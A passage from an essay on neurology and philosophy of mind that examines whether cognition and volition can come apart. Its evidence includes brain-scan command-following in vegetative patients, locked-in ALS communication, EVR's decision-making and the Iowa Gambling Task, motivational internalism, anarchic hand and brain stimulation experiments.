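| Minimally conscious, without following commands | 101 | 32 | 32% |
| **Response to commands at the bedside** | 112 | 43 | 38% |

The last row shows how often these tests miss people. All 112 patients could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, yet 69 (62 per cent) showed no response on MRI or EEG. In earlier studies of healthy volunteers, the proportion who responded ranged from 70 to 100 per cent. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining something repeatedly for several minutes takes more memory, attention and persistence than squeezing a hand once. The researchers also set strict thresholds because they would rather miss a real response than report a false one.

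If the tests missed the same share of patients who can follow commands but can't respond at the bedside as they did of those who can respond, about 156 of the 241 could follow commands. The two groups had different injuries, so this isn't a serious estimate, but it shows how little we can conclude from a negative result.

False positives probably don't explain the 60 positive results. Even if each MRI or EEG test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, we would expect only about 16 positive patients. It is more worrying that MRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, although both are meant to detect the same ability. Patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or the tests may measure different things. The detection rate also ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres. So it is reasonable to believe that a substantial minority of unresponsive patients can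 follow commands, but not that the true proportion is close to 25 per cent.

Later work sometimes misapplies this figure. *Can she hear me?* (2026), an article on what such patients may experience and suffer, says that up to one in four patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome may respond to commands in this way. But Bodien's one-in-four figure also covered minimally conscious patients. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, it was one in five.

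### What a positive result shows

Owen concluded that his patient was conscious because she had chosen to cooperate. He reasoned that imagining tennis on request requires intention, and that intention requires consciousness. Critics have questioned both claims.

One early objection was that the word "tennis" might activate the motor areas automatically, as the word "lemon" can make the mouth water. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted the full 30 seconds until the patient was told to rest, and that healthy people who merely heard such words did not show it. An automatic response also poorly explains the young man's answers, because nothing in a question about his father made him think of tennis, so he had to know the answer and apply the rule.

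Nachev and Hacker (2010) think the difficulty is conceptual and applies to any physiological evidence for mental states in vegetative patients. We learned what brain activity accompanies imagining tennis by studying people who could tell us what they were imagining. In a patient who has never told us anything, the same activity may accompany something else, or nothing. This is a good reason to be careful with a single scan, but it is less convincing once a patient answers questions correctly. If he had answered by blinking, nobody would have doubted that he understood, and it is hard to see why a change in blood flow that conveys the same answer should count for less. But only one of Monti's 54 patients answered questions this way.

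Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne took a more favourable view in "The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness" (2010). They thought the scans suggested, but didn't demonstrate, that some vegetative patients were conscious. Voluntary responses are a demanding test, and Shea and Bayne wanted a way to assess patients who fail it. They proposed looking for a cluster of features that tend to occur together in conscious people, so that a patient could count as conscious without having all of them.

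Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, accepts that patients who respond to commands in brain scans are probably conscious, but denies that the scans show intentional agency. He thinks these patients resemble people with severe akinetic mutism, who can't form and maintain intentions to act.

The philosopher Neil Levy sets out the reasoning in a blog post, *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*. Patients with akinetic mutism can follow instructions and answer questions when prompted in the right way, and some can even read a text and answer questions about it. The vegetative patients who responded in the scanner had damage in much the same parts of the brain, so they may have been complying in the same way, with the experimenter's voice prompting a response that the rest of us would need an intention to produce. Klein thinks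 that they are conscious for a different reason from Owen's, which is that people with milder akinetic mutism say they are in a curiously empty state, and some who recover remember what was going on around them.

If Klein is right, a positive scan shows cognition with very little volition, which would be useful evidence about whether the two can separate. A rival explanation is that the patients' intentions are normal but don't reach their muscles, as in locked-in syndrome. In 2015, Davinia Fernández-Espejo, Owen and a colleague found that one patient who could follow commands only in a scanner had damage to the fibres connecting the thalamus with the motor cortex. A patient who could respond at the bedside did not have this damage. Since those fibres help to carry out movements, the finding fits the rival explanation better than Klein's, at least for the first patient. Other patients may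 be as Klein describes.

The tasks are another difficulty for Klein. In akinetic mutism, a prompt typically wears off quickly, but the patients in the scanner repeatedly imagined tennis for half a minute at a time. Klein could answer that each period began with a new instruction. Researchers could test this by making the periods longer. If patients heard one instruction and then silence, the activity should fade within seconds in someone with the deficit Klein proposes, but someone who was only paralysed should be able to sustain it as long as a healthy person could.

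Even if the experimenter's voice starts the process, the patient may still form an intention. Levy disagrees, because he thinks an agent must be able to act somewhat independently of stimuli and respond flexibly. He compares prompted patients to plants, whose fixed responses to light don't make them agents. But Monti's patient did respond flexibly, since his answers depended on the question and on what he knew about his family. A shy guest who speaks only when spoken to still means what he says, and a patient might likewise need help only with starting.

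It may eventually be possible to check directly whether a movement is intentional. *Distinguishing intentional from nonintentional actions through eeg and kinematic markers* describes a model for telling deliberate blinks from spontaneous ones by the movement of the eyelid and the brain activity around it. Its developers tested it on three patients, one with locked-in syndrome, one with akinetic mutism and one in a minimally conscious state. It classified 12 of 14 sessions correctly. The other two were sessions of spontaneous blinking misclassified as deliberate, which is the error that would matter most here because it attributes intention where there was none.

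Levy also doubts Klein's evidence for consciousness. A recovered patient may remember a conversation because her brain stored it, without having been conscious of it at the time. And when a patient with a milder condition says that his mind is empty, a prompt may have elicited that answer too. These doubts are fair for any single report. But a commenter on Levy's post, from a group at Western University that uses Owen's technique, pointed out that doctors using the standard bedside scales also infer consciousness from a patient's ability to follow commands. If we reject this inference for brain scans, we should also reject it for a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand. Levy partly accepts this conclusion, because he suspects that patients may produce some of the responses on these scales out of habit.

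### Tests that don't require an intention

Suppose Damasio and Van Hoesen's patient had been in a scanner during the month when she had nothing to say. She would have understood the instruction to imagine playing tennis. But to follow it, she would have had to form the intention to imagine it, begin, keep going for 30 seconds, stop and start again, for several minutes. Even if she had nodded at the request, she might have imagined nothing. The scan would then have been negative, and a doctor could have concluded that she hadn't understood.

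An imagery test can therefore detect understanding only in patients who still have enough volition to do the task. It will tend to miss understanding in patients who have lost volition, who would provide the best evidence on whether understanding can survive that loss.

A simpler approach is to play speech to patients and see how their brains process it. Nicholas Schiff and colleagues did this in 2005, and *Can she hear me?* reports that the cortex of minimally conscious patients responded much as it does in healthy people. But a brain can partly process words without the person being aware of them. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* therefore classifies patients who only process language separately from those who follow commands. A test of understanding must also show that the patient is working out what the words or events mean.

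Lorina Naci, Owen and colleagues tried to do this with a film in 2014. They showed healthy volunteers a shortened version of Alfred Hitchcock's *Bang! You're Dead*, in which a small boy carries around a loaded revolver he has found, thinking it's a toy. As the volunteers watched, activity in their frontal and parietal lobes rose and fell together. It was highest when other viewers rated the film most suspenseful and when following it left people least able to do a second task. The researchers then showed the film to two patients. In one of them, who had been behaviourally unresponsive for 16 years, this activity closely followed the healthy viewers'.

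The suspense comes from knowing both that the gun is loaded and that the boy doesn't know it is. A viewer who saw only a child holding an object would have no reason to react more strongly when he points it at someone. So the result is some evidence that the patient was making inferences about the plot. He didn't have to carry out an instruction, and the film could hold his attention without effort on his part.

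The film still may not work as a test of understanding for a patient who doesn't care about anything. Such a patient could understand that the boy might shoot a stranger and be completely indifferent, and it isn't clear that his brain would follow the same pattern. So the film doesn't require volition, but it may still require motivation. The result also comes from a single patient, and researchers can't ask him what he thought of the ending.

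Other measures require even less of the patient. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?* reports on a patient with extensive damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, who appeared to be in a vegetative state. The ordinary EEG was severely disorganised, which seemed to confirm this. The researchers then used several other methods, including sending magnetic pulses into the brain and recording the electrical response. In conscious people, a pulse usually sets off a complex pattern across many regions, but in deep sleep or under many anaesthetics the response is simpler or stays local. They concluded that the patient was conscious but had complete akinetic mutism. The patient later began to respond during rehabilitation.

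This case shows that akinetic mutism can be severe enough to look like unconsciousness, so some patients diagnosed with a vegetative state may be conscious but lack volition. But we can't tell from their pulse what they are thinking. They may be following everything people say around them, or they may have the empty mind that Damasio and Van Hoesen's patient described.

### Whether thought stops when the will has no effect

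Akinetic mutism starts with damage to the systems that produce intentions, whereas amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, so patients lose the ability to carry their intentions out. With a ventilator, some live long enough to lose even their eye movements, a condition doctors call the completely locked-in state. They can't communicate by blinking, as Bauby did.

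Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer suggested in 2008 that completely locked-in patients, who can no longer move at all, may eventually lose goal-directed thinking. They reviewed 35 severely ill patients, most of them with ALS, whom their group had trained to communicate through brain-computer interfaces by changing their brain activity. Among patients who could still move something, even if only their eyes, the more paralysed used the interface as well as the less paralysed. But none of the seven completely locked-in patients learned to use it even to say yes or no.

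To explain this, Kübler and Birbaumer drew on research about learning. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever keeps pressing, but it gradually gives up if the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. A completely paralysed man may want his pillow moved and try to ask, but nothing happens, however often he tries. His attempts might die out in the same way, and with them the thinking that led up to them. He might still hear and understand people, since the hypothesis is only that goal-directed thinking depends causally on the will having some effect in the world.

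Seven failures are weak evidence for such a bold idea. ALS sometimes damages the frontal lobes as well as the nerves that control movement. Patients who have been motionless for a long time may also see poorly, sleep at odd hours or lose concentration, and researchers can't easily tell when they are awake. Any of these problems could prevent someone from learning to use an unfamiliar device. Kübler and Birbaumer left open whether a patient who had mastered an interface earlier could go on using it after losing all movement.

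The analogy with the rat is also imperfect, because thinking can succeed without movement. If a paralysed man tries to remember the words of a song and they come to him, he has succeeded. He can also multiply 17 by 6, plan a holiday he will never take, or compose a letter in his head. These efforts still have results, so there is no obvious reason for them to die out. We might expect him to give up trying to call the nurse long before he gave up trying to remember songs. Strawson's Weather Watchers, who think about the weather though they know they can't affect it, are in a similar position.

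In 2017 Birbaumer, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported that four patients who were completely locked-in, or close to it, had answered yes-or-no questions correctly about 70 per cent of the time. This seemed to refute the hypothesis that Birbaumer had helped to propose. The researchers had used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the patients' brains. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the patients had communicated. The German Research Foundation found scientific misconduct, and the journal retracted the paper in 2019. The study therefore isn't evidence that completely locked-in patients can answer questions, though the patients may still have been able to think.

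Chaudhary, Birbaumer and a larger team published a much better case in 2022. Their patient was a man in his thirties with ALS who had communicated with his eyes until shortly before he lost reliable control of them. Surgeons placed two small grids of 64 electrodes each in areas of his brain that control movement. For almost three months, the team asked him to try to move parts of his body but could not get a usable signal.

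They then tried a different method, in which a computer turned the firing rate of some of his nerve cells into a tone that rose as the cells fired faster, and he tried to make it match a target. Once he could do this reliably, he used a high tone for "yes" and a low one for "no". The computer read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one. He managed about one letter a minute.

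With this system he asked for particular foods, including goulash soup, for music by the rock band Tool, and for his head to be raised when he had visitors. He also told his young son that he loved him. These sentences are more convincing than yes-or-no answers would have been, because random signals are very unlikely to spell out such specific requests. Given the earlier paper's history, it matters that the case doesn't depend on a subtle statistical result. But the system was far from reliable, and he produced intelligible text on only 44 of the 107 days on which he tried to spell freely.

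The man had goals and thought about how to reach them. He also raised subjects nobody had asked him about, such as wanting his head higher when people came. The professor, by contrast, could talk perfectly well but never asked his neurologist a question. A person can therefore lose either the ability to move or the ability to start their own thoughts while keeping the other.

His case refutes the claim that goal-directed thinking stops as soon as a person loses all control over his body. It also counts against the claim that such thinking stops within a few months, since he kept trying even though his efforts had no effect for most of the first three months after the operation. It doesn't refute the claim that such thinking stops more slowly, because he had been able to communicate until shortly before the surgery, and afterwards a team was visibly trying to reach him, which gave him a reason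 to persist. Kübler and Birbaumer would find it much harder to explain a person who learned to spell after ten years without any means of reply.

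## Patients whose actions come apart from what they know or intend

The man with ALS had intentions that his muscles couldn't carry out. Other patients move and speak easily, but their actions conflict with what they know or intend. Some can explain which choice is best and then make a different one. Others pick up and use things they had no plan to use, or have to hold down one hand with the other. These patients may help to show whether knowledge can survive without its usual influence on action, and whether orderly action can occur without any intention.

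### EVR's bad decisions

Two years after Antonio Damasio and Van Hoesen described the woman who had nothing to say, Damasio and Paul Eslinger reported a very different patient, whom they called EVR. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), EVR had been prudent and responsible at home and at work until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes.

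Afterwards he lost his money in disastrous business ventures, divorced twice and couldn't keep a job. *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (Jasser, 2017) recounts that he needed two hours to get ready for work, and that some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. Before going out to dinner he might compare restaurants' seating, menus and management for hours and still not choose one. Some people thought he was malingering because his measured intelligence was superior.

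In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. They described everyday social problems and moral dilemmas, and asked him to think of solutions, predict consequences and say what someone should do. He did as well as healthy people or better. In Damasio's 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, a patient called Elliot, who seems to be the same man, suggests many sensible options in one such session and then says he still wouldn't know what to do. The tests never required him to choose an option and face its consequences.

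EVR married, invested money and looked for work, so he clearly wanted things and isn't much like the bookkeeper, who has no wants. His case shows that a person can keep a good deal of practical knowledge after it has stopped guiding his life.

It is less certain how much social knowledge such patients keep. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, whereas nine patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes were not. Patients with ventromedial damage also largely neglected harmful intent when they judged other people's actions (Young, 2010). If a woman puts sugar in a friend's coffee believing it is poison, for example, most people condemn her for what she tried to do, but these patients gave her intent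 little weight. EVR scored well on problems that someone had already put into words for him, but outside the laboratory he had to notice for himself that a friend was offended or a business partner was lying.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others designed a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to reproduce these patients' bad decisions in the laboratory. A player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins a fixed sum, but some also carry a loss. Players don't know beforehand how the decks differ or when the game will end.

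| Deck | Win on each card | Pattern of losses | Lost per 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but very large | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent but small | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare | $250 | +$250 |

The bad decks look better at first. A player who starts with deck B wins $100 nine times in a row and then loses $1,250.

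In 1994 Bechara's team reported that healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing A and B. In 1997 the team added a step, stopping the game after the first 20 cards and every 10 cards after that to ask players what they knew about it. They also began recording skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly.

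In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) report that healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from a bad one, while they still couldn't say which decks were good. On average they had a hunch by about the fiftieth card and a clear understanding by about the eightieth. The patients didn't sweat before risky choices, though they did react after winning or losing. Several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

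Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. Somatic markers are emotional signals, arising in the body or in the brain's representation of it, that a person has learned to associate with the outcomes of an action. When a player considers deck B, the signal acts as an alarm, even if she isn't aware of it. Ventromedial damage disables the alarm, so knowing that the deck is bad doesn't put a patient off it. Greene and Haidt (2002) say that such patients can't "feel their way through life" and conclude that normal decisions depend more on emotion and less on reasoning than many people have believed.

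### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they volunteered. When asked to "tell me all you know," people often leave out things they have noticed, especially if they aren't sure of them yet. Maia and McClelland therefore asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and say which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one for the rest of the game.

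From the first round of questions onwards, most of the students knew which decks had paid them best so far, and they reported this more reliably than they acted on it. Maia and McClelland (2005) add that by the fiftieth card at least 80 per cent knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. Asking another 20 students the original, vaguer questions reproduced the 1997 results. The apparent gap between choosing well and knowing why therefore seems to come from the questions Bechara's team asked.

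This removes a reason for thinking that unconscious feelings guided the choices, but, as Maia and McClelland note, it doesn't prove that conscious knowledge did. The sweating also may not be a warning, because the bad decks in the original game had the most variable results. When other researchers made the good decks vary more, players sweated more before choosing the good ones.

Bechara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. They rely on the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. But those patients may have struggled to give up a habit that paid off early in the game, because the bad decks start well. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues,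 patients learned to touch one pattern on a screen and not another. After the rewards switched, the patients often kept touching the old pattern, even though they could say that the rewards had changed.

Bechara and colleagues answer that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon a habit, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland think routing the signal through the body would be slow and unnecessary, because the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, where damage causes the same difficulty. The results with shuffled cards support Maia and McClelland's view, since patients who lacked alarm signals should have played badly however the cards were arranged. In a critical review, Dunn and Lawrence also find that support for the somatic marker hypothesis comes largely from this one game.

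Both sides accept that some patients concluded that the bad decks were bad without sweating beforehand. This is evidence that people can reach such a conclusion without an anticipatory feeling, which is nearly the opposite of what people often take the patients to show. But the patients still reacted to wins and losses, and those reactions may have helped them learn, so their case isn't evidence that reasoning can do without affect altogether.

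Feeling may matter more for bringing reasoning to an end. *Descartes' Error* describes another patient with ventromedial damage, whom Damasio offered two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of half an hour going through the reasons for and against each, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man accepted at once. In Russell and Wefald's terms, he kept thinking long after further thought had stopped being worthwhile. His individual inferences were sound, but he didn't treat the choice as too trivial for so much reasoning.

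The day before, the same man had driven to the laboratory on icy roads. He crossed a patch of ice calmly, although another driver had just skidded on it, panicked and hit the brakes. Bechara and colleagues also accept that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks. So feeling can hinder good decisions as well as help produce them.

### Knowing what is right without being moved

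Philosophers have used the same patients to test motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate people by themselves. In the strong form that May describes, anyone who judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it, though another motive may be stronger. A woman who thinks she ought to help a friend move house may invent an excuse, but on this view she must have been at least slightly inclined to help. An amoralist, who makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them, would be a counterexample if one existed.

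Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that patients like EVR are counterexamples to internalism, the view that moral beliefs always motivate. These patients give the same answers to moral questions as other people but aren't inclined to act on them, and their skin responses suggest that they lack the usual emotional reaction. Internalists could weaken their claim to allow for these patients, but Roskies argued that it would then be too weak to be interesting.

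Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that the patients may not believe what they say. He accepted that they understand moral concepts and reason well with them, but a person can reason from a premise without believing it. For example, someone may see that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong too, yet have no view about whether enslaving them is wrong.

Roskies (2006) answers in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that a person who accepted only such conditionals couldn't say whether it is wrong to sell human beings. The patients can say, and they give the same answer as everyone else. Cholbi might reply that they merely suppose what the rest of us believe, but he would then have to explain why brain damage had turned their lifelong beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

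Cholbi also argued that a person believes something only if she behaves as its believers characteristically do, and that these patients don't behave that way. Roskies thinks this argument fails on either reading of "characteristically". If it means "always", Cholbi has assumed the internalism he is defending. If it means "usually", the patients may be the exceptions.

He also argued that the patients are bad at reading other people's minds and so may misreport their own. But they fail a test on faux pas, which requires realising that a remark has hurt someone's feelings, and pass the standard tests of whether a person understands that others can have false beliefs. Roskies adds that people can know their own beliefs without being able to attribute them to anyone else. For example, Fermat knew that he believed his last theorem but had no reason to think anyone else did.

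I think Roskies has the better argument. The only strong reason to deny that the patients have moral beliefs is that they don't act on them, but this assumes that people can't hold moral beliefs without acting on them, which is the point in dispute.

To explain the patients' condition, she suggests that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, much as HM could recall his earlier life after losing the ability to form new memories. On her model, damage in adulthood cuts moral beliefs off from the systems that produce emotion and motivation. Moral belief and motivation are therefore connected only causally, by the brain's wiring.

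The model predicts that people who suffer the damage very early will never learn what EVR knew. In 1999 Steven Anderson and others described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage in early childhood. Their behaviour was more antisocial than EVR's, and their moral reasoning was also poor. Two patients aren't many, but they show why evidence from people whose damage occurred in adulthood has limits. EVR could reason about right and wrong without the usual feelings, perhaps because he had them while he was learning.

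### First-person judgements

Kennett and Fine, in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, argue that none of this evidence undermines internalism. They think the doctrine concerns the judgements people make, while in a situation, about what they themselves should do now. A man who tells a doctor that people ought to return lost wallets is making a different kind of judgement from a man holding a stranger's wallet who thinks, "I ought to give this back." Saver and Damasio tested EVR on situations described to him, so he may have kept his general moral knowledge but stopped making the judgements that are supposed to motivate.

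Jasser gives this reply some support. She lists difficulty turning abstract, third-person moral claims into first-person practical knowledge as a typical feature of ventromedial damage, and says she has seen no account in which patients speak specifically of what they "ought" to do. The gambling task comes closer to what Kennett and Fine require, because a patient may say that a deck is bad and then choose from it. But judging that a deck loses money is different from judging that one ought not to choose it, and the stakes are only play money. Researchers could ask patients immediately before each choice which deck they ought to take, and see whether they take it.

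Even that experiment might not settle the matter. A patient could say that he ought to take deck C, feel slightly inclined to, and still take deck B because it attracted him more. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, thinks something like this happens: the patients form weaker judgements about what they ought to do, which motivate them only weakly, and their standing desires for larger and quicker rewards outweigh that motivation. This is consistent with the evidence, but she needs a way to measure the strength of a judgement that doesn't depend on how much it motivates the person, because otherwise any failure to act would count as a sign of a weak judgement.

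Skin conductance can't show that the motivation is entirely absent either. Yang, a philosopher at Xiamen University, doubts that it measures motivation at all. People pay bills and brush their teeth without sweating, yet they must have some motive for doing these things.

Jasser objects that Roskies treats the problem as a moral one, even though EVR ruined his own life at least as thoroughly as he disappointed other people. Jasser proposes that internalism should cover everything a person judges she ought to do, all things considered, including what is merely prudent. I don't think this alone helps internalists, because if the patients really judge that they ought to look after their own interests but have no motivation to, the wider version is also false.

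A related dispute bears on Bilgrami's question of whether a thinker has to be an agent. Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett argue that people who can't imagine themselves in their own past and possible futures lack something that moral agency and moral judgement require. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* replies that a person might make moral judgements without being a moral agent, and that at least some patients with this impairment seem to do so.

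Whoever is right, these cases are relevant only to beliefs about what to do. EVR's case is good evidence that such beliefs can lose most of their effect on what a person does, but not that they ever lose all of it.

### Objects that prompt their own use

EVR made bad choices, but in 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal damage who didn't seem to choose at all. When he put a jug and a glass in front of them, they poured water and drank it. A patient given a second pair of spectacles might put them on over the first. The patients used the objects for their normal purpose, though nobody had asked them to, and Lhermitte called this utilisation behaviour.

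When Lhermitte asked his patients why they used the objects, they said they thought he wanted them to. That is a reasonable inference if a doctor silently hands you a comb, and it would mean they were just trying to oblige him. Tim Shallice and colleagues tested this explanation in 1989 by leaving objects near a patient while they gave him other tasks. He still picked the objects up and used them, though he had instructions to do something else, which a wish to please the examiner doesn't explain.

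Drubach, Rabinstein and Molano (2011), in *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, describe the same behaviour in people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. They treat it as one kind of stimulus-bound behaviour, in which a person can't hold back an automatic response even when the circumstances make it foolish. One of their patients attacked a much bigger man who had jokingly called him "shorty". It isn't clear whether patients who reach for a comb feel an urge to, as some people do when surgeons electrically stimulate the brain, or find themselves combing their hair without one.

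Many people with this dementia also lose their initiative. According to Drubach and colleagues, families complain that a patient left to himself "just sits around the house". The same disease can therefore make a person do too little on his own and respond too readily to whatever is in front of him. This could happen if the same frontal systems both start intended actions and restrain unintended ones. The police officer who never asked for food but ate whatever he was given, and the mute patient who picks up a ringing phone, may have had a milder version of this combination.

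Shallice and the psychologist Donald Norman proposed a theory that would explain this. In it, familiar objects trigger well-learned routines, which compete until the strongest one runs. A separate supervisory system, which depends on the frontal lobes, intervenes when a person needs to do something unfamiliar or resist something tempting. If damage weakens this system, the routines still run, and the person's surroundings determine which ones.

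### Anarchic hand

In anarchic hand, the hand's action interferes with what the patient is trying to do, whereas a patient who drinks from Lhermitte's glass has no other plan for the drinking to interfere with. Liepelt and Brooks (2017), in *Understanding Body Ownership and Agency*, mention a woman with frontal damage who insists that her left hand has a mind of its own. The neurologist Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described another woman who was having dinner with her family when her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. A little later it grabbed her brother's ice cream. She was embarrassed and tried to restrain it with her other hand.

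These patients know that the hand is theirs but deny that they are moving it. The damage is often on the inner surface of the frontal lobe opposite the hand, or in the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. A common explanation is that the inner frontal areas help people start their own actions and suppress other actions, while areas further out respond to visible objects. If damage on one side removes this suppression, the opposite hand responds to whatever is within reach. Della Sala's group suggested that utilisation behaviour results from damage to both sides. The patient then has no intact intention that conflicts with the action, and so doesn't object to it.

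The hand's movements are skilled. To take hold of an ice cream, it has to move to the right place and close by the right amount, so the brain must be perceiving the object and controlling the fingers. By the definitions used here, cognition guides this action without volition, since the woman neither intended the movement nor wanted to make it.

Her action was *purposive* only if something in her was aiming at a result. Her hand put fish bones in her mouth, which suggests that nothing was, since nobody wants to eat bones. The hand seems to have followed the routine of picking something up from a plate and putting it in the mouth, whether or not it was worth eating. The patient who put on a second pair of spectacles did something similar, since they couldn't have helped him see. Habit explains these mistakes better than a hidden goal does.

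Some patients are harder to explain in this way. One hand may button a shirt while the other unbuttons it. Two habits could produce this struggle, since an open shirt is a familiar cue for buttoning and a buttoned one for unbuttoning, even though it looks like a conflict between two people with different aims. To find evidence of a goal, we would have to block the hand and see whether it found another way to the same result, or make the result unpleasant and see whether the hand stopped. If it did both, we would have some reason to think that part of the patient's brain wanted something she didn't.

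So far, these disorders are better evidence of action without volition than of motivation without reasoning. Most of the patients can reason, and their unintended actions show little sign of wanting. The disorders therefore don't supply the missing half of the double dissociation, a patient who wants and pursues things but can't reason.

### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia, by contrast, do what they meant to do but feel that someone else did it. A patient may pick up a pen or comb his hair without difficulty, yet say that an outside force moved his fingers.

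Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed an explanation in 2000. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain works out the commands that will move the hand there and sends them to the muscles. It also uses a copy of the commands to predict where the hand will go and how the movement will feel. When the sensations match the prediction, the brain weakens them, which is probably why people can't tickle themselves. According to Liepelt and Brooks, people normally recognise their actions as their own through a comparison of this kind.

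On this theory, patients with delusions of control send the right commands, so their hands go where they intended. But the brain's prediction of how the movement will feel is either wrong or isn't compared with the actual sensations. The brain therefore doesn't dampen those sensations, and moving their own arm feels to patients as if someone else were moving it. In anarchic hand, the movement does conflict with what the patient is trying to do, so she is right that something is wrong with it.

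An experiment by Blakemore and others supports part of this account. Most people find a touch on the palm less intense and less ticklish when they produce it themselves than when an experimenter does. Patients who heard voices or felt that others controlled their actions rated the two touches about the same.

The theory explains the delusion less well. A missing prediction should make a movement feel strange, but people often have strange sensations in their limbs, for example after sleeping on one arm, without concluding that someone else is controlling them. Something must also have gone wrong with how these patients interpret the experience or check their explanation of it. That is a fault in cognition, and the faulty prediction may be one too.

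Their volition may be much less impaired than they think. A man who decides to pick up a pen, reaches for it and closes his fingers round it has formed an intention and carried it out, whatever he says about it afterwards. If people can be this wrong about whether they acted, we should also be cautious about the professor's and LD's reports that nothing is going on in their minds.

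## Experiments that add or remove drive in people and animals

Strokes and tumours often damage several things at once, but in an experiment, researchers choose what to change and try to leave everything else alone. If they can undo the change, as KD's doctors did when they stopped his levodopa, they can compare the same brain with and without the change. Researchers have added drive with electric currents and drugs, and taken it away by altering genes. They have also removed most of an animal's cortex to see whether the animal still wants things.

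### Wishes from an electrode

Brain surgeons sometimes keep a patient awake so they can pass a weak current through a spot and ask what the patient notices before they cut. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues used this method with seven patients (*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, 2009). They stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and the premotor cortex, which is further forward and helps prepare movements.

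| Stimulation | Did the patient move? | What the patient reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal, weaker current | No | A strong wish to move |
| Parietal, stronger current | No | Having moved |
| Premotor | Yes | Not having moved |

Applying the current to the right side of the parietal cortex made patients want to move the left hand, arm or foot, and applying it to the left side made them want to move their lips and talk. With the stronger current, they were sure they had moved, though muscle recordings showed no activity. Discover's *Found a Part of the Brain That Makes You Want to Move* quotes a 76-year-old man who, when asked if he had moved, answered, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth."

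He presumably didn't think that rolling his tongue would do him any good. If he really wanted to roll it, then a want can arise, rather like the urge of Quinn's man to switch on radios, without any reasoning about what acting on it would achieve. But he could still understand the question and describe his wish. The current added one want to a mind that already had all four faculties, so the experiment can't show that a mind could want things without any cognition.

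He may also have been describing something other than a want. Parietal areas help predict how a movement will feel, the kind of prediction Frith and his colleagues used to explain delusions of control. Desmurget suggests that the stronger current set off a simulation of the movement, which made patients think they had moved. The weaker current might produce a fainter simulation, which a patient would naturally call a wish because he normally expects to move when he wants to. The British Psychological Society notes that stimulating the supplementary motor area, in the frontal lobes, also produces an urge to move. Commenting on Desmurget's results, Haggard said the next question was how the frontal experience differs from the parietal one. If the parietal experience is a prediction, it belongs more with cognition than with motivation.

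Seven surgical patients are also a small and unusual group. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one of them had a tumour near the stimulated spot, which may have caused the surrounding cortex to reorganise. It also reports that magnetic pulses to the parietal cortex of other people produced no sensation of movement, but the pulses were mostly aimed at a different area. Parietal stimulation also does not always prompt action. In *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018) found that stimulating another part of the parietal cortex blocked voluntary hand movements.

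### A feeling of resolve

In *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) describe producing something closer to drive in two people with epilepsy. Doctors had put electrodes in the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. When Parvizi stimulated part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near where Crick had located the will, both patients said they expected a challenge and felt determined to overcome it. One compared it to driving towards a storm he had to get through. PAAIA, an Iranian-American organisation that has profiled Parvizi, quotes a patient who called the feeling positive, "like: push harder, push harder, push harder to try and get through this".

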